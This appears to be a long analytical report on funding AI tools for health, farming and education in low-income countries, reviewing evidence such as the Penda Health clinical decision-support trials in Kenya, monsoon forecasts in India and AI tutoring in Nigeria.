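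The simplest reason not to wait is that people are dying now, and better AI will come too late to help them. In his annual letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), Gates wrote that deaths of children under five rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. He blamed the increase, the first this century, on rich countries giving less. Suzman adds that sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers, and he hopes AI can help the existing ones look after more patients.

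This is a strong argument against leaving the money in the bank, but it supports buying bed nets as much as funding clinic software. To prefer the software, a funder needs evidence that it saves more lives per dollar than the nets, or at least that it might after further testing.

### Waiting for lower prices

Even a funder who ignores forecasts about transformative AI might wait because today's models are getting cheaper quickly. In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and about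 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

These figures come from tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the price of good advice in Hausa about a baby's fever may not fall at the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which prices fall each year by a factor ranging from about three, on one mathematics test, to a thousand.

For a clinic aid, it hardly matters which of these estimates is right. Suppose a visit costs $5 in staff time, medicine and rent, and the AI model adds a realistic four cents. After a year, the model would cost about 0.3 cents a visit if prices fall 13-fold and 1.3 cents if they fall threefold. Either way, waiting saves the clinic three or four cents a visit, less than 1% of the cost. The delay makes sense only if the AI's help is worth less than that saving to the patient, in which case the tool is hardly worth installing.

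A clinic also doesn't have to wait for lower prices, because it pays for a model by the query and will pay less as prices fall, unless it has signed a long contract at a fixed rate. Equipment is different because a funder that buys an X-ray machine with built-in AI this year can't get a refund when a cheaper one comes out.

Lower prices do matter when the model makes up most of a programme's cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a spoken AI tutor costs 50 cents an hour to run and each child uses it for 200 hours a year. That is $100 per child, so $10 million pays for 100,000 children. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money pays for 1.3 million children a year later. Even a threefold fall would pay for about 300,000. In this case, it makes sense to test the tutor on a few thousand children first and hold most of the money back.

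Research that runs models for long periods, such as screening possible vaccines, could also gain from waiting, although a delay would postpone any discovery. The gain would be smaller for a team that always needs the newest model, because the 13-fold fall in price is for a fixed level of performance. If a team moves to a better model every year, its bill may barely change.

A charity with usage credits may do best to save some of them if it has plenty of time before they expire. If a company passes on a 13-fold price cut, $100,000 in credits will buy as much next year as $1.3 million buys now, for work that today's models can already do.

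### What depends on the arrival date

A funder can settle several of these disagreements without deciding when transformative AI will arrive.

| Argument | Does it depend on the arrival date? |
|---|---|
| Slow programmes will lose their value | Yes, and on how long AI's benefits take to reach poor countries |
| Invested money will do more good later | Mostly. It needs large improvements soon, in a world that still needs aid |
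| Markets neglect poor users | No. Companies have the same incentives for as long as these users can't pay |
| Early choices shape who benefits | Partly. Contracts and rules can become hard to change even if AI progress stalls, but early arrival would leave less time to correct them |
| People are dying now | No, although early arrival could make survival more valuable if cures reach the survivors |
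| Models are getting cheaper | No. Prices have already fallen this fast without transformative AI |

The case for waiting is much stronger for the education part of the foundation's $1 billion pledge than for health or farming. A clinic aid that catches a missed symptom helps that patient the same day, and good advice about pests helps a farmer at the next harvest. If better AI arrives early, it will take away little of either benefit once the tool is in use. Education gets about $400 million, and much of its benefit comes years later, when the children start work. Tutors that talk with each child for hours are also the tools most likely to benefit from lower prices.

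That makes education the best candidate for delay, though not every education tool needs to wait. Pollard describes a tool that helps teachers rework their lesson plans around what a class has understood least. It can run once for a whole class, so the model should cost very little per child. A funder worried about both early arrival and high prices could pay for tools like that now and wait a year or two before buying every child an AI tutor.

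## Do AI tools for health workers make patients healthier?

The best evidence on whether AI tools for health workers make patients healthier comes from a group of private clinics in and around Nairobi. An AI tool there helped health workers write better notes and treatment plans, but a trial with more than 9,000 people found no clear improvement in patients' health.

Care in low- and middle-income countries could improve a lot. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' report of that trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in these countries are among people who had already reached the health system. In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma rather than a doctor. Clinical decision support is software that checks or advises such health workers during a consultation.

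### From a good model to a healthier patient

An AI tool may recommend the right treatment for pneumonia without helping the child. The nurse may close the alert without reading it, or read it and prescribe the usual drug anyway. Even if the nurse follows the advice, the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug.

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, with 30 experts, divides evaluation into four levels that match these steps.

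| What has to happen | Level in the playbook | Question for a clinic aid |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | Model | Is its advice safe and correct on typical cases? |
| Staff use it | Product | Do clinicians try it, and do they keep using it? |
| Decisions change | User | Do they test, prescribe or refer differently? |
| Patients do better | Impact | Do fewer patients stay ill, go to hospital or die than without the tool? |

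The early tests take little money or time. For the first, the playbook calls for at least 30 to 50 model cases with expert review, which a small charity could manage in a few weeks. The last test needs a comparison group and usually takes a year or more. Stopping before then is risky because, according to the playbook, no single lower-level measure reliably predicts long-term outcomes.

AI companies mostly work on the first level. In *Evaluating AI* (2025), a Center for Global Development panel discussion, Mohammed Husain of OpenAI described HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions and answers that the company collected with help from about 250 physicians. It tests, for example, whether a model responds properly to an emergency. Husain acknowledged that a good score doesn't show that anyone will adopt the model or that health will improve. On the same panel, Gabriel Demombynes of the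 World Bank said companies were bombarding health officials in developing countries with claims that AI could do everything a doctor does, and that officials found it extremely hard to tell which claims were true.

### Penda's study of 39,849 visits

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in the Nairobi area and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's typed notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a coloured signal. Green means the model has found no problem, and yellow offers advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up when the model finds a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

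Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of how such a tool can help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, so she listened to his chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that Njeri says she would otherwise have missed.

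Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of Penda's AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically, which solves much of the adoption problem, although busy clinicians can still dismiss an alert without thinking about it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, after Penda gave the second version to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians looked for mistakes in the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Korom and colleagues estimate that using the tool throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

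Avoiding one diagnostic error for every 18 visits is a large effect. It also implies that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda called patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors had done no harm that patients had noticed by then. With the tool, the figure was 3.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

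Grading care from notes also favours a tool that improves notes. If the tool reminds a clinician to write down how long a cough has lasted, the record looks better even if the clinician had already asked. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the grader, its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors, an even larger benefit than the physicians' grades showed.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians may have improved, as Korom and colleagues suggest, or learned what to type to avoid the alert. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or OpenAI, which is another reason for an independent test.

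Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned of "premature celebration" and pointed out that a second study of the same tool had given a different result (Okumu 2026, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*).

### The randomised trial

That second study was a randomised trial. Agweyu and colleagues randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers to use AI Consult, while the other 51 used the same electronic records with the tool switched off. Because chance decided who got the tool, researchers can attribute any difference between the groups to it. The team enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026.

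The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems.

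Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician didn't (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the team concluded that the tool had not clearly reduced failures.

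| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use for patients with a fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Antimalarial given without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
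| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

### How more failures can mean a lower adjusted risk

The group with the tool had more failures but lower adjusted odds of failure. This can happen when that group has a larger share of its patients at clinics where failure is common for other reasons. In this invented example, the tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined.

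| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool's total is worse only because three-quarters of its patients went to clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes that problem, and the adjustment in the Penda trial does roughly the same thing.

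Within Penda's clinics, patients were split very unevenly between clinicians with the tool and those without it. The trial randomised clinicians, so the balance at each clinic depended on who worked there and how many patients they saw. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware.

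The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison and was the team's main analysis. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex, diagnosis and other factors moved it a little further in the tool's favour, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). But there were only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, so the result depends a good deal on how the statistical model separates unlucky clinicians from bad ones. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker support than it seems.

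Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant. That figure is adjusted. Before adjustment, more patients had a treatment failure in the tool's group than in the comparison group. The team's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, as is serious harm from common problems, but a small benefit is quite possible.

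### What clinicians did with the advice

The tool improved the notes. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 70% higher with the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's own writing.

Prescribing hardly changed. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of at least 38°C with the tool, and 79% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for a prompt to change, but note that this group of patients was small. Clinicians with the tool prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 cents per patient. That was more than the model's cost of four cents per visit, but may not have covered the software, training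 and support.

The expert panel also checked 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

Clinicians must often have ignored good advice. They completely disregarded 232 of the 1,000 alerts, and the panel had doubts about only 82, so at least 150 of the disregarded alerts were sound. The panel also thought that in 71.6% of cases clinicians made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice. Since so few alerts were bad, most of those wrong choices must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

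This helps explain why the model's accuracy did so little for patients, since a red alert can't help if the clinician acknowledges it but doesn't change the patient's care. There were also good reasons not to force clinicians to follow the alerts. About one alert in 25 was unsafe or inappropriate, and the clinician can see the patient, while the model has only the typed notes. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

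The trial team linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but 33 is too few to rule out rare harms. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so the researchers, ethics committees and a monitoring board did the safety checks.

### Why a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves. Better decisions about illnesses such as colds make almost no difference to how patients feel two weeks later.

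Suppose the tool cuts failures by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. In a trial of this size, the group with the tool would have about nine fewer failures. Luck alone often moves the count by ten or more, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the tool had helped. By a standard calculation, they would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more after accounting for similar results among patients of the same clinician.

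Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. Two outside academics consulted by the team estimated that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and the chief AI officer of PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, gave Michigan Public a figure of 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

A benefit too small for a 9,000-patient trial to detect could still matter. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer failures per 1,000 visits would mean about 2,000 fewer a year. But nobody yet knows whether the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year or none. A 14-day follow-up would also miss much of the benefit for someone like Njeri's young patient, whose heart defect might not have made him seriously ill for months.

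Care at Penda may also be hard to improve. Penda is a private, urban group with regular audits and feedback, and an earlier system of fixed rules had raised its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The same tool might help more in a rural public clinic where care is worse, or it might help less because the power fails or the recommended test isn't available.

Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", and is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. A month after the researchers submitted their paper, the two organisations announced Horizon1000, their plan to reach 1,000 African clinics. The plan may turn out well, but the Penda trial didn't prove that patients recover better.

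### What a newer model could change

GPT-4o is long out of date. Even during Penda's first study, OpenAI was about to release stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark of AI at one moment, not a fixed estimate of what it can do. Penda can easily switch to a new model because AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions.

Eliminating bad advice, the most obvious way a better model could help, would have changed only the 82 of 1,000 alerts that the panel didn't rate as safe and appropriate. Getting clinicians to act fully on the alerts would have changed up to 805 cases. On this evidence, clinicians' response to the advice limited the tool more than the quality of the advice did.

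The panel reviewed only red alerts, so this comparison leaves out problems that GPT-4o never flagged, such as a missed sign of meningitis. A stronger model might catch more of these. It might also give fewer false alarms, which could make clinicians trust the remaining alerts more. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, because advice is awkward to use if it arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment. With a model that is both fast and better at hard cases, Penda would not have to choose between the two.

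Other results would probably change little with a new model. Treatment failure would still be uncommon, so a trial would still need a huge number of patients to detect a small gain. A new model can't supply a missing drug, and it may not be able to persuade a clinician not to give antibiotics to a feverish child whose parents expect them. Korom and colleagues, who included OpenAI staff, wrote in 2025 that the main bottleneck in health AI had become putting models to use rather than improving them.

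A capable enough model could do a different job. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who wasn't involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI could draft notes to give clinicians time for more patients, or talk to patients directly. The Penda results provide little evidence about either use. A tool can be valuable without doing better than a trained clinician if it reaches people who would otherwise see nobody.

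### Nigeria and the problem with grading notes

In Nigeria, a different team tested whether better-looking notes mean better care (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). They gave an LLM tool to community health extension workers, who have less training than doctors, at two outpatient clinics. Each worker wrote one plan for a patient before seeing the model's feedback and another afterwards, according to the study's registration (Abaluck, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*).

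The design compares two plans for the same patient, so an uneven mix of patients can't distort the result as it could at Penda. A fully trained doctor at the clinic saw each patient and judged the plans without knowing which was made with AI help. As a further check, Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections.

The health workers liked the tool and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients after reading its advice. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the plans made with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The tool led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found.

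This makes the Penda results on notes less impressive. Two groups of doctors judged the same tool differently, and those who had seen the patients were less convinced. A plan can read well and still be wrong for the patient, for instance if the health worker described the symptoms badly and the model gave sensible advice about the wrong illness.

In the Kenyan study, clinicians acted fully on only a fifth of red alerts, so it seemed that greater compliance might have helped. But in the Nigerian one, health workers changed their decisions much more readily, and the changes brought little improvement. Getting clinicians to follow the advice may therefore not be enough.

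Clinic doctors' assessments and laboratory tests can't show whether patients recovered faster. But they reflect the patient's condition more directly than ratings of the notes do, which suggests that future trials should not rely on reviewers who never meet the patient.

### Tuberculosis screening

Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a simpler task for AI. The software gives each image a score, and people with high scores then take a laboratory test that can confirm the disease. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the World Health Organization (WHO) has endorsed such software for people aged 15 and over. It adds that X-rays often find tuberculosis before symptoms appear, and that the software is useful where there are few experts to read the images.

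A good X-ray reading also leads more directly to a health benefit than a good clinical note does. Drugs cure most cases of tuberculosis, and treatment stops people from infecting others. If the software finds a real case that staff would have missed, and the patient completes treatment, they almost certainly benefit.

*AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this kind of software in Tamil Nadu, India. Mobile units with digital X-ray machines went into communities to look for TB cases. The software exceeded the WHO's minimum standard for accuracy, and the team concluded that it improved detection compared with five districts that used conventional screening.

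The districts weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference could come from how common tuberculosis was or how well each team worked. Several researchers were employees of DeepTek, a medical imaging company. A stronger study would assign districts randomly and count how many people started and finished treatment.

Local conditions also affect how well the software works. A programme has to choose the score at which it sends people for a laboratory test, and a lower threshold catches more cases but wastes more tests on healthy people. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly in Uganda, compared one threshold for everyone with different thresholds for different groups. Such studies test accuracy, which is the first step, and a programme will need to review its threshold whenever it changes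 its software.

The case for the Global Fund's $170 million spending on tuberculosis screening is therefore stronger than the case for general clinic assistants, even without a randomised trial of the Tamil Nadu programme. The tool does one narrow task, a laboratory can check the answer, and an effective treatment exists. A newer chatbot is also less likely to replace this screening, because the X-ray machines and laboratory tests are needed whichever software reads the image.

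### EVAH, a fund for better trials

Trials like Penda's are rare in poor countries. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a study that found 86 randomised trials of AI health tools worldwide between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. In February 2026 Gates, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced $60 million for Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), a fund that pays local researchers to evaluate tools that are ready for use. J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center run it.

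EVAH's first call covered decision support for frontline health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. According to a University of Ghana notice, it offered up to $1 million for each study of how a tool works in practice, lasting up to a year, and up to $3 million for each study of a tool's impact, lasting one to two years. The full $60 million would pay for 20 impact studies at $3 million each.

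EVAH's *Research Projects* lists the first awards. They include:

- a randomised trial of decision support for frontline health workers in two Indian states, Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh
- a randomised trial in Malawi that compares a health information system with and without AI for children with pneumonia
- a trial in Ethiopia in which clinics switch between using and not using a tool built into their electronic records
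- a study of LLM support in pharmacies in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria
- a study in Uganda and Pakistan of a tool that predicts severe infection after a caesarean section
- an evaluation of anaemia screening without a blood sample in Nepal

The pharmacy study could be especially useful because many people buy medicine without seeing a clinician. AI advice there would be an alternative to a shopkeeper's guess rather than a trained officer's judgement, so patients may have more to gain.

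Choosing sicker patients would also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose 20% of patients with some condition do badly, instead of the 2% in Penda's trial. Detecting a one-tenth reduction in bad outcomes would then take about 12,000 patients instead of 146,000, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Childhood pneumonia and infections after surgery are better candidates than general primary care. EVAH's maximum grant would give a trial of 139,000 ordinary patients about $22 per patient for recruitment, telephone calls and expert review.

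Another difficulty for the trials is that AI models keep changing. The Center for Global Development advises researchers to test one frozen version, or only a few, because otherwise they can't tell which version produced the result. But the results may then apply to a model that clinics no longer use, as happened with GPT-4o. The think tank also says that researchers who evaluate a tool only once miss the chance to improve it continually. Researchers could keep improving the tool and still track the effects of different versions if they kept a comparison group without the tool for the whole trial and recorded exactly when each new version arrived.

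EVAH has no further calls planned. Its impact studies can last two years, so some results may not be published until late 2028 or later. By then the Gates Foundation's two-year pledge will have ended, and the foundation will have decided how to spend most of the roughly $400 million it has set aside for AI in health.

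## Do AI tools raise farmers' incomes and children's learning?

An accurate monsoon forecast helped Indian farmers eat better within a year, and AI tutoring has raised test scores in several African trials. It is less clear that either makes people richer, because trials of whether farm chatbots raise incomes are still running and the tutoring trials ended long before the pupils started work.

Funders mostly pay for two kinds of AI tool for farmers, rain forecasts and chatbots. Farmers use the forecasts to decide what to plant and when. The chatbots answer questions in the farmer's own language, such as how to treat spots on a tomato plant.

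### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial of forecasts for smallholders. The researchers randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups and followed 5 to 10 farmers in each village. One group got a forecast of when the monsoon would start, another got insurance tied to the start date, and the third got neither.

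The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change their crops or the amount of land they planted. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, tests on fifty years of past weather suggest that it is right about 73% of the time. Burlig and colleagues don't describe it as an AI forecast, and the method dates from 2016. Their trial therefore measures the value of a good forecast to farmers, whatever kind of model produces it.

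That year the forecast was for the monsoon to start at an average date. A late monsoon usually means a poorer harvest, so this was bad news for farmers who had expected the rains early and good news for those who had expected them late. The table compares each group with farmers who had the same expectations but received no forecast. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the forecast had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

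| Outcome | Farmers who had expected early rain | Farmers who had expected late rain |
|---|---|---|
| Land planted | 22% less (p = 0.003) | 21% more (p = 0.061) |
| Spending on the farm | About 10% less (p = 0.417) | 31% more (p = 0.017) |
| Harvest | 25% smaller (p = 0.039) | 22% larger (p = 0.187) |
| Farm profit | 40% lower (p = 0.089) | 6% lower (p = 0.850) |

Farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast changed little. Those who got bad news put more effort into other businesses. Their business profit rose by an estimated $80, but this gain was uncertain and much smaller than the estimated $400 fall in their farm profit.

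Farmers clearly acted on the forecast, but farm profits didn't clearly rise in any group. Burlig and colleagues think this was partly because floods in early July destroyed more of the valuable crops that optimistic farmers had planted. Among the 46% of farmers who escaped the floods, profits rose for those who had got good news. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

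Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all the forecast villages (p = 0.040), and a combined index of consumption, savings and assets improved slightly. This is direct evidence that families were better off, which the Penda trial could not show for patients, but it comes from one state in one unusual year.

Insurance changed farmers' investment by about as much as the forecast did, but less usefully. The farmers it encouraged to invest more were mainly those who expected early rain, and they would have cut back if they had seen the forecast. Insurance also costs much more to provide.

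Farmers use forecasts of the next few days for smaller decisions. In a trial in Pakistan summarised by the Innovation Commission (2025), a University of Chicago initiative, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was coming. In Colombia, text messages about weather and prices reduced farmers' labour costs.

### What AI adds to a forecast

Traditional forecasting simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one day's conditions tend to lead to the next day's. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) write in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that free AI models now match or beat the leading physical models on many measures, using a fraction of the computing power. A small team can therefore produce a forecast for one region and one farming decision,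 a task that used to require a national weather centre's budget.

In 2024, before its AI programme began, India's government texted weather forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. In 2025, AI monsoon forecasts went to 38 million. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains how researchers built them by combining AI weather models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect at each point in the season. The forecasts gave farmers the chances of the monsoon starting locally on different dates. Other public forecasts gave either one date for the whole country or too little notice for many planting decisions.

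In Precision Development's phone surveys after the 2024 messages, 90% of farmers said the information was useful for planting decisions. That is encouraging, but a farmer can find a forecast useful and still be worse off for following it. A farmer who plants because a message says the steady rains have started may lose the seed and have to replant if a dry spell follows.

Low prices make bad forecasts more likely too. The OpenAI Foundation's forecasts cost 60 cents per farmer, so if they are accurate, they need to help only slightly to be worth the money. But Aitken and colleagues warn that governments and funders often can't tell a good forecast from a bad one, so sellers have little reason to pay for quality. In one hypothetical case, an official pays millions for a model that is 30% better than historical averages, unaware that free models are 45% better than those averages.

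Even a generally good AI weather model can get wrong the forecasts a farmer needs. Several leading models predict a little drizzle on days that turn out to be dry. This hardly affects their average error, but a farmer who needs a dry day to harvest may see twice as many wet days forecast as actually occur. AI models are also hard to test fairly because they have trained on nearly all the available weather records, and a model can perform very well on years in its training data.

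Aitken and colleagues propose shared standards under which forecasters would compare their models with free ones, test them on years of data not used to build them, and check that farmers understand the messages. Some farmers, for instance, may think a 90% chance of rain means a lot of rain. Funding such standards would be an enabling investment.

### Farm chatbots

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how five chatbots work in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer asks a question by phone, WhatsApp or an app. Software turns the speech into text and translates it, and a language model looks up relevant farming documents and local data on weather, soil or prices. The software then translates the answer back and reads it aloud. If it transcribes the name of a pest incorrectly, the farmer may get advice about the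 wrong pest.

The Gates Foundation and GIZ, Germany's development agency, were partners in those pilots. In a study of 800 farmers, the chatbots had a high net promoter score of about 60 (the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unhappy with it). But the users were unusually well educated, and Collis and colleagues had not yet tested whether yields or livelihoods improved.

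Digital Green's Farmer.Chat is one of the largest services of this kind. It has nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries and works in 14 languages, according to *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* (60 Decibels, 2025). 60 Decibels, a firm that surveys the customers of social programmes, interviewed 450 farmers by phone in July and August 2025 and found that most Kenyan users were new to digital advice and trusted the chatbot.

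These surveys show that farmers will use a chatbot and often act on its answers. They can't show how much the farmers would have earned without it. People who download a farming app may be more ambitious than their neighbours, and good rain can improve a harvest even when the advice was poor. Some answers may also be of no use, because they recommend fertiliser the farmer can't afford or repeat what the farmer already knew.

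Simpler digital services are the closest precedent for AI farming advice. *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, a Devex article by researchers in the field, reports more than 15 randomised trials of text messages, recorded voice advice and videos in eight countries. It cites a combined analysis that found higher crop yields overall, although text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso had limited effects. An AI chatbot might do better because it can answer a farmer's own question, or worse because nobody checks each answer before the farmer reads it.

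Researchers are now running the trials needed to find out. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, an entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry), describes a study of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages. The study measures farmers' knowledge, methods, productivity and income, and should finish in March 2027. Another entry, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), describes a trial of AI farm advice that runs until January 2028.

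*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, covers 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria and measures yields and profit margins. All the farmers can use an AI chatbot, so the trial will probably show more about how to present risky advice than about whether having a chatbot helps.

The Gates Foundation's 48-month grant to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) for evidence on generative AI advice began only in July 2026, so the foundation was paying for chatbots well before it could know whether they raise incomes. That is reasonable for pilots, since researchers need something to test, but it would be harder to defend for a national service that a government had to keep running.

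IFPRI isn't entirely independent of Digital Green. Two of the researchers on the Kenyan trial work at IFPRI, and Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that the organisations have a long partnership and are testing the app with users together. The trial was registered in advance, which makes it harder to publish only the flattering results, but ideally a separate team should repeat it.

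### How much is 0.3 of a standard deviation?

Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. Suppose a class averages 50 marks and about two-thirds of the pupils score between 40 and 60. The standard deviation is then about 10 marks, so a gain of 0.3 standard deviations is 3 marks. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 62% of it.

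Three marks is more than most education programmes achieve. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of randomised trials in LMICs in which the median gain was 0.10 standard deviations.

Researchers also convert these gains into years of schooling, which makes them sound very large. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) converts a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in Sierra Leone into "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years" of extra progress. This implies that an ordinary school year adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The figure in years therefore reflects how little many pupils learn in a normal year at least as much as how well the AI teaches, and it doesn't mean that a pupil has covered another year of the curriculum.

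### Tutoring in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

The Nigerian trial took place at nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supervised and gave them opening prompts to make the chatbot act as a tutor. After six weeks, pupils who were offered the sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who weren't on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was 0.24.

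The comparison group had only its normal lessons, while the pupils with AI could have had up to 18 more hours of supervised English practice. Some of the gain may have come from those extra hours rather than from the chatbot. A third group with the same hours, teachers and textbooks but no chatbot would have separated the two effects.

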